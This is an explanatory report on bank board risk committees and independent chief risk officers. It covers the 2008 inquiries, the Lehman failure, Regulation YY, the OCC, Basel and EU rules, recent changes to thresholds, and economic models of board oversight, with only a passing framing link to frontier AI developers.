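# Board Risk Committees and Independent Chief Risk Officers: Bank Rules, Their Record and Their Use for Frontier AI Developers

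## Boards, risk officers and the lessons drawn from 2008

A risk committee is a part of a company's board of directors that approves and oversees how the company measures and limits its risks. A chief risk officer (CRO) is the executive who runs the staff doing that work, and is meant to be independent of the people taking the risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators in the United States and elsewhere required large banks to have both, and to let the officer report directly to the committee. They hoped someone would then restrain executives by enforcing a limit, stopping a plan, cutting a bonus or removing a person when the bank was taking on too much risk. Researchers, supervisors and investigators have since gathered a good deal of evidence on whether this happened. The question now also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose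 AI models, because parts of the arrangement are appearing in their practices and in proposals for them.

### Who does what in a bank

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors, who together form the board. The board hires the chief executive, sets their pay and can dismiss them. It also approves the strategy and the largest decisions, and management does everything else. Many directors of a large bank have jobs elsewhere or have retired from them, and the board meets only periodically, so most of what directors know about the bank comes from the managers they oversee.

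A board committee is a group of directors who handle one part of the board's work and report back to the rest. An audit committee oversees the accounts, and other committees usually handle pay and the search for new directors. The argument for a separate risk committee resembles the argument for an audit committee, because directors cannot judge a bank from figures they do not trust. An estimate of what a trading desk might lose on a very bad day does not come from the accounting system, and no common rulebook governs it, so somebody on the board has to ask how managers arrive at it. The board also decides the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of risk the bank may take. Managers turn that decision into limits, such as how much the bank may lend to one borrower or have tied up in commercial property.

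Below the board, banks divide the control of risk among three groups of staff, which bankers call the three lines. Suppose a branch manager wants to lend $400,000 to a baker who is buying the building her shop is in. The branch earns the interest and owns the risk, so a default would hurt its results. The risk function, a separate staff under the CRO, sets the terms for such loans across the bank (no more than 70 percent of the building's value, say) and tracks how much the whole bank has lent against shops. If the bank is close to its limit, a risk officer should be able to refuse the loan. A year later, the internal auditors pull a sample of loan files that includes this one and check whether the branch got a proper valuation and whether the risk officer actually looked at it.

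Compliance officers, who in many banks work alongside the risk staff, have a narrower job. They check whether a loan obeys the law, such as the rules on verifying a customer's identity, so a loan that passes their checks can still be a bad risk for the bank.

A risk officer is "independent" in the limited sense that their pay and career should not depend on the branch manager. The CRO is still an employee of the bank, and in most companies the chief executive has a large say in what happens to employees.

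### Why governments supervise banks

Most companies may take whatever risks their shareholders will accept, but governments limit the risks banks take because other people bear much of the loss. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any moment and lends the money out for years, so it can never repay everybody at once, and a rumour can make even a sound bank fail. When many banks fail together, the damage spreads to people who never dealt with them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the 2008 crisis, reported in its *Conclusions* that the government committed trillions of taxpayer dollars to rescuing companies and markets, and that millions of Americans still lost jobs, savings and homes.

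Deposit insurance, one of the United States' protections against bank panics, repays depositors from a public fund, up to a ceiling, if their bank fails. Insured depositors therefore have little reason to ask what the bank does with their money, and large lenders who expect a government rescue have little more. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) argues that banks need strong risk functions of their own because creditors have stopped imposing discipline and supervisors struggle to replace them. It attributes the supervisors' difficulty to the complexity of modern banks and the speed with which traders can change a bank's risks.

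Shareholders may not supply the missing caution, because they collect the gains when a large bet pays off and can lose no more than their stake when it fails. A board that serves them faithfully may therefore want more risk than depositors, the insurance fund or taxpayers would choose. This is why banks face supervision as well as rules. Supervisors send examiners into a bank to read its files, question its managers and order corrections.

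### The chief risk officer before the crisis

The CRO role is recent. *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (American Banker, late 2007) counted how many of the 25 largest US commercial banking companies had an executive responsible for all the bank's risks, not only its loans. Five had one a decade before the article, seven did five years before it, and 19 did by the end of 2006. The other six had a chief credit officer at that level. The big Wall Street investment banks lagged behind. The newspaper found no CRO among the top executives in the filings that Merrill Lynch, Lehman Brothers, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns made in early 2007.

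The post of chief risk officer (CRO) spread through commercial banking in the few years before the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. That timing proves little about whether the post works, since banks may well have created it because they were moving into riskier business. At JPMorgan Chase, the CRO retired at the end of 2006 and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, filled in. This arrangement would have broken a rule requiring an independent CRO, yet by late 2007 most observers thought the bank had controlled its risks rather well.

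People in the industry already doubted that the title of chief risk officer meant much. Kevin Blakely, a former CRO who was then running an association of risk managers, told American Banker that a chief executive could overrule or undercut the officer. A Deloitte partner added that filings show outsiders a title and a structure, but not how much power the officer has. Later statistical studies try to address this by also looking at the officer's pay and rank.

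### What the official inquiries found

While the crisis was still unfolding, supervisors began asking why some firms had lost much more than others. In the autumn of 2007, seven agencies from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States sent a long questionnaire to eleven of the world's largest banks and securities firms, then met each firm's senior managers in November. They published the results the following March as the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008).

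Most of the losses came from collateralized debt obligations, which firms had created by bundling bonds backed by subprime mortgages into new securities. Some firms had kept large amounts of the "super-senior" slices, which are the last to absorb losses and which rating agencies had graded as extremely safe. The firms that lost most kept valuing these slices at or near full price while the underlying mortgages were plainly going bad. Firms that did better had their own staff value such securities and did not simply trust the ratings. They also shared information between businesses. At some of them, managers learned about rising defaults from the consumer lending business and cut the mortgage assets that another business held. A few firms had identified the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up to a year to sell or hedge while that was still cheap.

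The supervisors found that some firms recognized the growing risks and reduced them, some recognized the risks but accepted them, and some did not understand them in time. Better reports to the top would have helped only the last group. The supervisors also noted that business lines at some of the firms with larger losses may have "freely exceeded" their balance sheet limits.

Advocates of independent risk functions often cite this comparison, as did Ellul and Yerramilli. But the supervisors wrote that risk functions needed authority within the firm as well as independence, and that a lack of independence "was not cited as an issue" at the firms they visited. Risk staff at the firms in more trouble did, however, have less contact with the people running the businesses. The Senior Supervisors Group recommended a committee of executives, rather than of the board, that would meet often and include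 the heads of risk and control as equal partners with the heads of the business lines. The chapter on oversight is about senior managers and hardly mentions directors, so this evidence does not directly support board risk committees.

This evidence is also thin, as the supervisors admitted. They studied only eleven firms, relied mainly on discussions with managers who already knew how their decisions had turned out, and covered events only through the end of 2007, nine months before the worst of the crisis. The Senior Supervisors Group returned to the subject in October 2009 with *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008*.

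The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission was blunter in its January 2011 report, concluding that "dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management" at many of the most important financial institutions were "a key cause" of the crisis. Senior managers at the insurer AIG did not know the terms and risks of the company's mortgage derivatives, and Merrill Lynch's leaders were surprised to learn how much super-senior debt they held. Citigroup's chief executive told the commissioners that a multibillion-dollar position in highly rated mortgage securities would not have caught his attention. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored mortgage company, took on more risky loans just as house prices were peaking, in pursuit of market share, profits and bonuses. The commissioners also complained that "risk management became risk justification" and that mathematical models were used in place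 of judgment.

They also criticized the supervisors, who in their view had ample power and chose not to use it, and who kept rating institutions as safe and sound until shortly before those institutions collapsed.

Four commissioners dissented from the majority's conclusions. *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2011), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that both sides nevertheless agreed that decision-making inside the big firms had failed. It criticized the Commission for saying little of use about why those firms had failed as organizations, which one would need to know in order to fix them. The criticism seems fair, because showing that governance failed does not show that a particular committee would have prevented the failure. Congress wrote the risk committee into the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, six months before the Commission reported.

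### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the court later appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to examine why it had failed. Lehman had roughly 450 risk professionals, a risk appetite limit for the whole firm and a ceiling on the size of any single transaction. Valukas (2010) testified to Congress that Lehman's managers decided in late 2006 to disregard the ceiling because it had made them miss profitable deals, and that the firm went on to close dozens of transactions far above it. When Lehman exceeded its other risk limits, it raised them, according to a Courthouse News report of the hearing. By the summer of 2007 some executives were worried that the firm could not fund everything it had promised. One of them, Ian Lowitt, remarked that a firm has such limits because "markets do seize up."

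According to press reports from before the bankruptcy, Lehman removed its chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, in 2007. That September it announced that its chief financial officer, Chris O'Meara, would become global head of risk management and report directly to the chief executive, Richard Fuld, as American Banker noted at the time. The change appeared to raise the risk function's formal standing, but e-mails from Lehman's own risk staff, which the examiner collected, suggest that senior managers had been disregarding their risk managers and the firm's policies and limits.

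The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversaw the big investment banks, knew that Lehman was exceeding its risk limits and "simply acquiesced", the examiner, Valukas, said in testimony reported by the Los Angeles Times (2010). He also found no viable legal claim that Lehman's officers had breached their duties by ignoring the limits or keeping the board uninformed, or that the directors had breached theirs by failing to monitor the firm. Managers could therefore set aside the firm's internal limits without incurring legal liability. This does not show that oversight was good, because American law gives directors wide discretion in business decisions.

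### Existence, information and effect

A risk committee or risk officer can exist and be well informed without changing what executives do, so each of the three needs separate proof. Lehman had risk staff and limits, and people inside and outside the firm knew the limits had been breached, but the deals closed anyway.

Banks name their committees and senior officers in public filings, so researchers can easily count how many have a risk committee or a chief risk officer. Showing that a committee was informed is harder. It requires the committee's minutes, the papers managers sent it, or interviews with people who were in the room, and even these may not reveal what managers left out. The effect of a committee or officer is the hardest to show, because it requires some idea of what the executives would have done otherwise. If a bank with a strong risk officer avoids a disaster, the officer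 may have prevented it, or a cautious board may have both hired the officer and kept the bank out of trouble.

A risk officer's successes also tend to be hard to observe. Eugene Ludwig, a former head of one of the US bank supervisors, told American Banker that a risk officer is "always proving a negative", since nobody sees the loss that did not happen. Blakely thought that the best officers have the authority to say no but rarely need to use it, because the business heads see the same data and drop the deal themselves. Counting vetoes will therefore miss some of the effect, while differences in losses across banks will also reflect luck and the state of the economy.

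## What the rules require of risk committees and chief risk officers

Section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act requires the Federal Reserve to make large listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of US banks) set up a risk committee. The committee must oversee risk management across the company and include at least one risk-management expert and as many independent directors as the Federal Reserve thinks appropriate. The section does not specify how often the committee should meet or what it may approve or refuse, and it does not mention a chief risk officer.

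The Federal Reserve set the remaining requirements in 2014 through Regulation YY, using a broader power in the same Act to regulate risk management at big banks. Section 252.22 now covers holding companies with assets of at least $50 billion but less than $100 billion, and section 252.33 covers those with $100 billion or more. The wording of the two sections is almost identical, except that the larger companies' committees also have duties over liquidity, which is a bank's ability to pay out cash when depositors and lenders ask for it. Both sections go further than Congress required by covering unlisted as well as listed companies and by requiring a CRO.

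### The committee

Under both versions, the committee approves and periodically reviews the company's risk-management policies. It also oversees the "risk-management framework", the procedures and systems that carry out those policies. The framework must cover the company's operations worldwide and have ways to spot and report risks, including new ones, and to make sure somebody acts on them in time. The company also needs procedures that make particular managers and employees responsible for risk, keep the risk function independent, and connect risk controls to managers' goals and pay.

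The rules are more specific about the committee's form. It must have a written charter approved by the full board and report directly to the board. Risk must be its "sole and exclusive function", so a bank cannot comply by adding risk to the audit committee's agenda. The committee must meet at least once a quarter, receive a report from the CRO at least that often, and keep full records of its proceedings, including its decisions. An independent director must chair it, and at least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. Examiners can read the committee's records later, and directors will find it hard to deny having received a warning that was minuted.

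The minimum of four meetings a year is low for overseeing a business whose risks can change within hours. A committee that meets so rarely cannot judge individual deals, but it can set the terms on which managers make them and check afterwards whether managers kept to those terms, which is roughly what Federal Reserve section 252.33 requires. The section does not expressly give the committee power to stop a transaction, cut a bonus or dismiss anyone. Directors get such powers from company law and from whatever the full board has delegated to the committee.

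Regulation YY also doesn't specify who must agree before a bank raises a risk limit. The committee approves policies, while the CRO oversees "the establishment of risk limits". If a bank writes its main limits into its policies, it will need the committee's approval to change them. Otherwise, it may be able to raise a limit without asking a director when the business has outgrown it, as Lehman Brothers did. Liquidity is an exception, since section 252.34 requires the full board of a company with $100 billion or more in assets to approve, at least once a year, how much liquidity risk the company may take.

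### The chief risk officer

The CRO must also have experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The CRO oversees the limits, the framework's policies and systems, and the testing of the company's controls, and checks that the businesses stay within the limits. The CRO must report weaknesses and emerging risks to the committee, and is responsible for resolving the weaknesses "in a timely manner".

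The rules don't give the CRO powers to match that last duty. Suppose the CRO finds that the commercial lending business keeps approving loans on out-of-date property valuations. Fixing this means making the head of that business, who works for the chief executive, slow down and pay for new valuations. The CRO can report the problem to the committee and argue for a fix, but can order one only if the bank has given the post that authority.

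The best-known part of the rule requires the CRO to report directly to both the risk committee and the chief executive. Reporting to the chief executive gives the CRO rank and a better chance of hearing about plans while they can still change. If the chief executive does not want to listen, the CRO can go to the committee. When Lehman announced the appointment of a new head of risk in 2007, the announcement mentioned only a reporting line to the chief executive. But Regulation YY does not define direct reporting. It does not require the committee to meet the CRO without the chief executive present, and the chief executive may still appraise the CRO's work.

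The pay clause is similarly loose. The company must ensure that the CRO's pay and other incentives are "consistent with providing an objective assessment of the risks" it takes. A bonus tied to trading profits would be hard to reconcile with that standard. A bonus in company shares might be allowed, although it gives the CRO some reason to want a profitable year. The clause also does not require directors to set the amount.

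Regulation YY has no clause on dismissing the CRO or on whether the CRO may hold a second job in the bank. The chief executive could hardly also be the CRO, because the CRO has to report to the chief executive. The regulation does not expressly prohibit a chief financial officer from also serving as CRO, but a bank with that arrangement would struggle to show that its risk function was independent.

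Foreign banks with at least $100 billion of assets in the United States follow a variant in section 252.155. A committee of the global board, which can be the bank's ordinary risk committee, oversees the risks of the US business. The bank also appoints a US chief risk officer, who works in the United States and normally reports to that committee and the global CRO rather than to a chief executive. The US chief risk officer must also meet regularly with Federal Reserve staff. If a foreign bank owns its US banks through an American parent company, that company needs its own risk committee.

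### Dismissal, second jobs and access to the board

Other rulebooks cover some of the matters that Regulation YY leaves open. The closest comes from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the part of the US Treasury that supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve often oversees a large group's parent company while the OCC oversees its main bank. In 2010 the OCC began applying "heightened expectations" to large banks, and in 2014 it turned them into written guidelines, known as the heightened standards (OCC, 2025).

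The guidelines are much more detailed than Regulation YY. According to Mondaq's *OCC Proposes To Raise Threshold For Applying Guidelines Establishing Heightened Standards*, a bank should have a written risk governance framework that is based on a written statement of its risk appetite and divides the work among the three lines of control. Mondaq's *OCC Proposes Higher Threshold For Applying Heightened Standards* also lists a strategic plan covering at least three years and limits on concentrations of risk.

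The guidelines' most important provisions for the CRO, whom they call the chief risk executive, are in their definition of independent risk management. A risk function counts as independent only if the board or its risk committee approves every decision to appoint or remove its head, and approves that person's pay each year. The head of risk sits one level below the chief executive and has unrestricted access to the board and its committees, and no executive from a front-line business may oversee the risk staff. Risk staff should tell the board or its committee about significant cases in which they and the chief executive disagree about a risk, or in which the chief executive fails to hold a business to the framework. The bank should also have a procedure for deciding whom to inform when a business breaks a limit, up to the board and the OCC.

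These are guidelines, so a bank that falls short of them has not automatically broken a rule. The OCC may require the bank to submit a plan to correct the problem. If the bank does not submit the plan or carry it out, the OCC can issue an order that is enforceable in court.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres to agree on common standards, but it cannot bind any bank. Its 2015 *Corporate governance principles for banks* contain the fullest list of protections for the CRO. The board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position, and should review and approve the CRO's pay and budget. A bank that removes its CRO should say so publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles also object to "dual hatting", so a chief operating officer,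 chief financial officer or chief auditor should in principle not also be the CRO. The CRO should have no responsibility for a business that earns revenue. The CRO should have unimpeded access to the board or committee, and non-executive directors should be able to meet the CRO without other senior managers present.

Article 76 of the European Union's Capital Requirements Directive has legal force through the member states' laws implementing it. It requires banks that are significant because of their size or complexity to have a risk committee of non-executive board members. The committee advises the board on risk appetite and strategy, but the whole board remains responsible for risk. The committee also has two tasks that Regulation YY does not give American committees. It checks whether the prices the bank offers customers reflect the risks, and must propose a remedy to the board if they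 do not. It also examines whether the bank's pay incentives take account of risk and of how likely the expected earnings are.

The directive also bars a bank from removing its head of risk without prior approval from the "management body in its supervisory function". In Germany this body is the supervisory board, and in a bank with a single board it is the directors acting as overseers of management. The head of risk must be able to go directly to this body. The head of risk must also be an independent senior manager with no other main responsibility, although a smaller or simpler bank may give the job to another senior person if this creates no conflict of interest. Amendments adopted by the EU in 2024 extended the protection against removal to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

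| Text | Legal force | Removing the CRO | Holding another post | Access to the board | Veto for the CRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 165(h) | Statute | No provision | No provision | No provision | None |
| Regulation YY | Binding rule | No provision | No express ban | Reports directly to risk committee and chief executive | None |
| OCC heightened standards | Guidelines the OCC can enforce by order | Board or risk committee approves | No front-line executive may oversee risk staff | Unrestricted | None |
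| Basel principles (2015) | International standard, not binding | Board or risk committee approves, and the bank discloses it | In principle no | Direct, including without other managers | None |
| EU directive, Article 76 | Binding through national law | Board approves in advance, in its supervisory role | No, except at smaller or simpler banks | Direct where necessary | None |

Requiring board approval makes it harder to remove a CRO quietly. The chief executive has to explain the decision to directors who have heard from the CRO every quarter and may know about the disagreement behind it. The requirement protects the CRO much less when directors generally defer to the chief executive. A chief executive can also exclude the CRO from meetings, understaff the department, or offer a generous settlement so that the CRO resigns. The Basel principles come closest to addressing this because they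 also give the board control of the CRO's budget and involve the supervisor when a CRO is removed, but they are only recommendations.

### No right of veto

None of these texts gives the CRO a legal right to stop a transaction. Suppose the head of commercial lending wants to exceed the bank's limit on loans secured by shops by $2 billion. The CRO objects, but the chief executive sides with the lending business. Under Regulation YY, the CRO monitors compliance with the limit and so should report the breach to the committee. Under the OCC's guidelines, the risk staff should also tell the directors that they disagree with the chief executive. The bank can still make the loans unless the directors step in.

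A bank can give its CRO more authority than this, and many banks let risk officers refuse individual loans. The European Banking Authority, which writes guidance for supervisors across the EU, allows for this in its guidelines on internal governance. Under the guidelines, a bank that lets its head of risk veto a loan, an investment or a new limit should define which decisions the veto covers and how managers can appeal. This applies to decisions taken below board level, so the directors can still overrule the risk officer.

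There are reasons not to give chief risk officers a legal veto. Boards are responsible for a bank's risks, and an officer they could not overrule would be making decisions that the board has to answer for. An officer who must approve every large deal also shares responsibility for those deals, and may be slower to report that one has gone wrong. But without a veto, the rules depend on persuasion. They are meant to get the right information to directors who have the power to act, and they let those directors decide whether to use it.

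### Which banks the rules cover

Congress originally required listed bank holding companies with assets of $10 billion or more to have a risk committee. Regulation YY, which the Federal Reserve published in March 2014, required companies with $50 billion or more to meet the full set of requirements, including having a CRO, from January 2015. Listed companies with between $10 billion and $50 billion had to have a committee from July 2015 but did not need a CRO.

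In May 2018 Congress loosened these requirements with the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The act raised the asset threshold for the risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. It also raised the threshold for most of Dodd-Frank's other stricter standards, such as those on liquidity, from $50 billion to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to apply them to banks above $100 billion. The Federal Reserve implemented these changes with its 2019 "tailoring" rule, which sorts the biggest banks into four categories and keeps the CRO requirement for every holding company with at least $50 billion. A company has about two years to comply once its average assets reach $50 billion, and about one year to comply with the larger banks' version once they reach $100 billion. The requirements stop applying only after a company stays below $50 billion for four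 quarters in a row.

The dollar thresholds have not changed since. US output in current dollars rose by roughly 40 percent between 2019 and 2025, so a $100 billion threshold that had kept pace would now be about $140 billion. Banking Dive reported that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, suggested in January 2026 adjusting thresholds by nominal GDP, which counts both growth and inflation. The following month, the *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) asked for a one-time catch-up followed by automatic adjustments, on the grounds that banks were moving into stricter categories without becoming riskier relative to the banking system. It noted that a House committee had passed H.R. 6553, a bill to do the same by statute. In June, two banking trade groups called recalibration "urgently necessary," according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge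 Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026).

Bowman then announced on October 6 that the Federal Reserve's board would consider proposals later in the year to update its thresholds and adjust them every five years. She also promised a wider look at the tailoring categories but gave no new figures, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). In The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*, a TD Cowen analyst welcomed the plan because banks would no longer face stricter supervision simply for growing in line with the economy. Bowman testified on December 1, 2026, that the Federal Reserve was still developing a proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

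Indexing the thresholds would probably change risk committee requirements less than capital or liquidity requirements. The $50 billion threshold for listed companies is in the statute, so the Federal Reserve cannot raise it without Congress. Moving the $100 billion threshold would hardly matter either, because the committee and CRO requirements are nearly the same above and below it. The Federal Reserve could, however, release some banks from the CRO requirement, which is not in section 165(h), and could release unlisted companies from both requirements.

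The OCC's plans would have a larger effect. In December 2025 it proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion. The standards would still cover a smaller bank if its parent company controls a covered bank, or if the OCC judged it highly complex or unusually risky. By Mondaq's count, the number of organizations under the standards would fall from 31 to five. The number of individual banks would be higher, since one organization can own several. The OCC argued that the change would reduce the burden on banks and focus the standards on those that pose the greatest risk to the system. It also asked whether to exempt well-capitalized and well-managed banks, and whether to give banks more freedom to divide work among the three lines.

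Comments closed on March 2, 2026, and the proposal does not appear to be final. In late November, *Bank Regulatory News And Trends* (Hare, Steelman and colleagues, 2026) listed recent decisions by the OCC and the other banking agencies without mentioning a final rule on the heightened standards. The bulletin covers only selected decisions, so the omission is only weak evidence, but the $50 billion threshold seems to stand for now.

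If the OCC adopts the change, it would still expect the banks it releases to maintain robust risk governance, as Mondaq notes, and their parent companies would still have to follow Regulation YY. But a national bank with $400 billion in assets would no longer have to take the dismissal or pay of its head of risk to the board, because that requirement is in the OCC's guidelines and not in Regulation YY. Many large state-chartered banks already have no such requirement. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises some of them, proposed its own governance guidelines in 2023 and withdrew them in March 2025.

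## When theory says a committee or officer would restrain executives

None of the rules gives the chief risk officer a veto, so the rules can work only if directors learn about a dangerous plan in time and then want to stop it. Economists and lawyers have found reasons to doubt that either will happen.

### Checking the figures

A bank's main assets are its loans, and outsiders cannot easily tell a good loan from a bad one. *Bank Governance* (Armour, Awrey and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a loan officer whose bank can see how many loans she makes and at what interest rates, but not how reliable the borrowers are. If the bank pays her for volume and high rates, she has a reason to lend to people who accept a high rate because nobody else will lend to them. Her results will look excellent for a year or two, and a director who reads only the profit figures will want more such lending.

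A risk committee can ask for other figures, such as how many of the loans made two years ago are now in arrears and how many the bank had expected. A full board, which also has to deal with strategy, accounts and appointments, is less likely to have the time or the knowledge. According to Armour and colleagues, banks developed separate methods for credit, interest-rate and liquidity risk, each about as complicated as its specialists could handle, and even senior managers struggle to add them up. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2014), Daniel Tarullo, then a governor, said that boards of financial firms may need more extensive information and monitoring than boards of other large companies.

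Better information helps only when a firm doesn't already know its risks, and some of the firms that the Senior Supervisors Group visited in 2007 had recognized the risks and accepted them. Directors also have to check the risks themselves. Armour and colleagues suggest that independent directors may have relaxed before the crisis because they assumed that regulators had risk under control. A committee of experts could lead the rest of the board to relax in the same way. The experts may also favour new risks because they feel able to judge them.

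### What a chief executive tells a watchful board

A chief executive may tell directors less if they monitor him more closely. Adams and Ferreira (2005), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, built a mathematical model of a board that both advises the chief executive and can overrule him. In the model, the company has to choose one large project, and the chief executive knows which group of projects is worth considering. If he shares this with the directors, they can better apply their own expertise and give him better advice. But they also have more reason to interfere, and he dislikes losing control.

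The model measures the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1. A more independent board finds it less costly to oppose the chief executive. He shares what he knows as long as independence does not exceed this threshold:

threshold = (V₀ − V₁) / (V₁ × (b − V₁))

Here V₀ is the uncertainty about the best project without the directors' advice, V₁ is the uncertainty that remains after it, and b is the value the chief executive puts on control. If b is no larger than V₁, he always shares his information. Otherwise, he tells the directors nothing above the threshold. Good advice generally raises the threshold, and putting a high value on control lowers it.

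Shareholders may therefore do best with a somewhat friendlier board, with which the chief executive will share information. In other cases, he is willing to inform even a fully independent board, or shareholders prefer such a board even though he tells it nothing. Preferring a board he won't inform makes sense only if the directors have a fair chance of learning the facts another way.

A CRO who reports directly to the committee could give it another source of information. The model does not include a risk officer, but it suggests pairing a tough committee with an independent CRO, whose reports would reduce the information the committee loses when the chief executive shares less. Adams and Ferreira also consider separating oversight from advice, as countries with two-tier boards do, so that the chief executive can seek advice without informing the people who might overrule him. A risk committee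 separates the two only partly, because its members also sit on the board that advises him.

In the model, the chief executive discloses only what he chooses, and directors cannot simply punish silence because they may not know what information they need. This problem can persist even though Regulation YY requires a report from the CRO every quarter. A chief executive who is thinking of buying a mortgage lender can make sure that every scheduled report arrives on time and still not mention the idea until the deal is nearly done.

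### Directors who want more risk

Even fully informed directors may approve a plan that is bad for the public. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, financed with 92 of debt and 8 of shareholders' equity. It can choose a safe plan that leaves its assets worth 103, or a risky plan that leaves them worth either 120 or 80, with equal chance. Creditors are paid first, up to the 92 they are owed, and shareholders get the rest.

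| | Value of assets | Creditors' share | Shareholders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 103 | 92 | 11 |
| Risky plan, good outcome | 120 | 92 | 28 |
| Risky plan, bad outcome | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Risky plan, average | 100 | 86 | 14 |

The risky plan lowers the bank's value by 3 on average but raises the shareholders' expected payoff by 3, so a CRO loyal to the shareholders would approve it. The creditors lose 6 on average. If the debt consists of insured deposits, the depositors lose nothing and the insurance fund pays the missing 12 in the bad outcome.

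Ordinary lenders who expected the risky plan would demand 104 back instead of 92 to break even on average, and the shareholders' expected payoff would drop to 8. The shareholders would then do better to convince lenders that the bank will stick to the safe plan, and an independent CRO could help make that promise believable. Banks have less need to make such a promise because deposit insurance and the prospect of a rescue already reassure their creditors.

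The shareholders' preference also depends on how much they have at stake. With 86 of debt and 14 of equity, both plans would be worth 17 to them, and with any more equity they would prefer the safe one. Minimum capital rules can therefore change what a CRO loyal to shareholders would approve.

Left to themselves, executives might be more cautious than shareholders, because their careers depend on one firm. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) explains that companies grant share options partly to overcome this caution. In the example, an option to buy all the equity for 8 would gain 3 under the safe plan and an average of 10 under the risky one, so an executive with such options has a much stronger reason to choose the risky plan.

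A CRO who serves shareholders would still stop some risks. A plan that returned 104 or 88 with equal chance would give shareholders only 6 on average, so the CRO should refuse it even if a trader stood to earn a bonus from it. In *Risk management, governance, culture, and risk taking in banks*, Stulz (2016) calls risks with no expected reward for the bank "bad" and expects a well-governed bank to remove them when that is worth the cost.

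Armour and Gordon argue that most shareholders of a very large bank should not want the gamble either, because they own shares in many other companies. In their example, a manager owns half of a bank with $1 million of equity. Diversified investors own the other half, along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90 percent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of wiping out the bank's equity, so each half of the equity gains about $100,000 on average. But if the bank's failure would also reduce the value of the rest of the market by 10 percent, the diversified investors lose $1 million on their other shares on average, leaving them $900,000 worse off overall.

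The bank's share price would still rise, because it reflects only the bank's own profits. A CRO guided by the share price would therefore approve a strategy that one who considered the investors' whole wealth would refuse. This argument applies only to banks large enough to disrupt the market. A mid-sized lender can cost the insurance fund a great deal without disrupting the market, so its shareholders' interests still conflict with the public's.

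Armour and Gordon propose making directors and officers of such banks liable for some large losses, though they say they are more confident about the problem than the solution. In his 2014 speech, Tarullo asked whether the law should change directors' duties to reflect regulators' objectives. *The Fed's Wake-Up Call to Bank Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) says this would give directors strong reasons to put supervisors' goals first. Regulation YY requires a risk committee but does not require its members to put the public ahead of shareholders.

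### When independence fails

*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trading floor where a trader proposes an investment and a risk manager approves or refuses it. The trader can choose between two investments with the same average value, one of which is riskier and pays more if it succeeds. Both then see a signal about which investment is more likely to succeed. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so the risky investment tempts her even when the signal favours the safer one. But she knows that the risk manager is more likely to refuse it, which would leave her with nothing. If this worries her enough, she proposes the investment the signal favours, so the risk manager can restrain her without having to refuse a proposal.

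Whether it worries her enough depends on pay. In a simple case of the model, the signal is right 70 percent of the time and the risk manager's chance of approving an investment is proportional to the reward he expects from it. Without a risk manager, the trader would go against the signal if a success with the risky investment paid her more than 2.3 times as much as a success with the other. A risk manager who earns the same from either success raises that threshold to 5.4. If he earns twice as much from the risky one, the threshold is only 2.7, so he adds little restraint. Poor information also weakens the restraint. If the signal is right only 60 percent of the time, the threshold is 2.25 even when the risk manager earns the same from either success.

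The bank can strengthen the risk manager by charging traders more capital for investments that go against the signal. In the model, a high enough charge always works, but the remedy weakens when information is poor or when the bank bases the charge on market prices that understate risk. Landier and colleagues cite the Swiss bank UBS, which passed its low borrowing costs on to its businesses before the crisis without adjusting them for what each business did.

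A trader can also persuade the risk manager to collude, for instance with the prospect of a job on the trading floor. This is more likely when the trader stands to gain much more than the risk manager does. Flat pay makes the risk manager indifferent to trading profits, but it may also make collusion more likely by leaving him much poorer than the people he checks. A high salary that does not vary with profits would help with both problems. Collusion has occurred in practice. After the trader Jérôme Kerviel lost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion, the bank's internal inquiry mentioned an operations employee who had colluded with him.

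The risk manager in this model sees every proposal, and his refusal is final. The bank rules guarantee a CRO neither. The main deterrent to a chief executive ignoring the CRO is the chance that the directors will hear of the objection and side with the CRO. If there is a one-in-two chance that they hear of it, and a one-in-five chance that they then side with the CRO, the chance that they stop the chief executive is only one in ten. A second reporting line might make it nearly certain that the directors hear, which would raise the chance that they stop the chief executive to about one in five, but it would not make them more willing to act. Directors who shared the shareholders' preferences in the earlier example would hear the CRO's objection and still approve the risky plan.

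Protection against dismissal matters earlier, when the CRO decides whether to object. A CRO who expects to be dismissed for objecting may stay silent, or word the warning so mildly that directors miss it. Requiring the directors' approval for a dismissal makes objecting less risky. Pay also affects whether the CRO wants to object.

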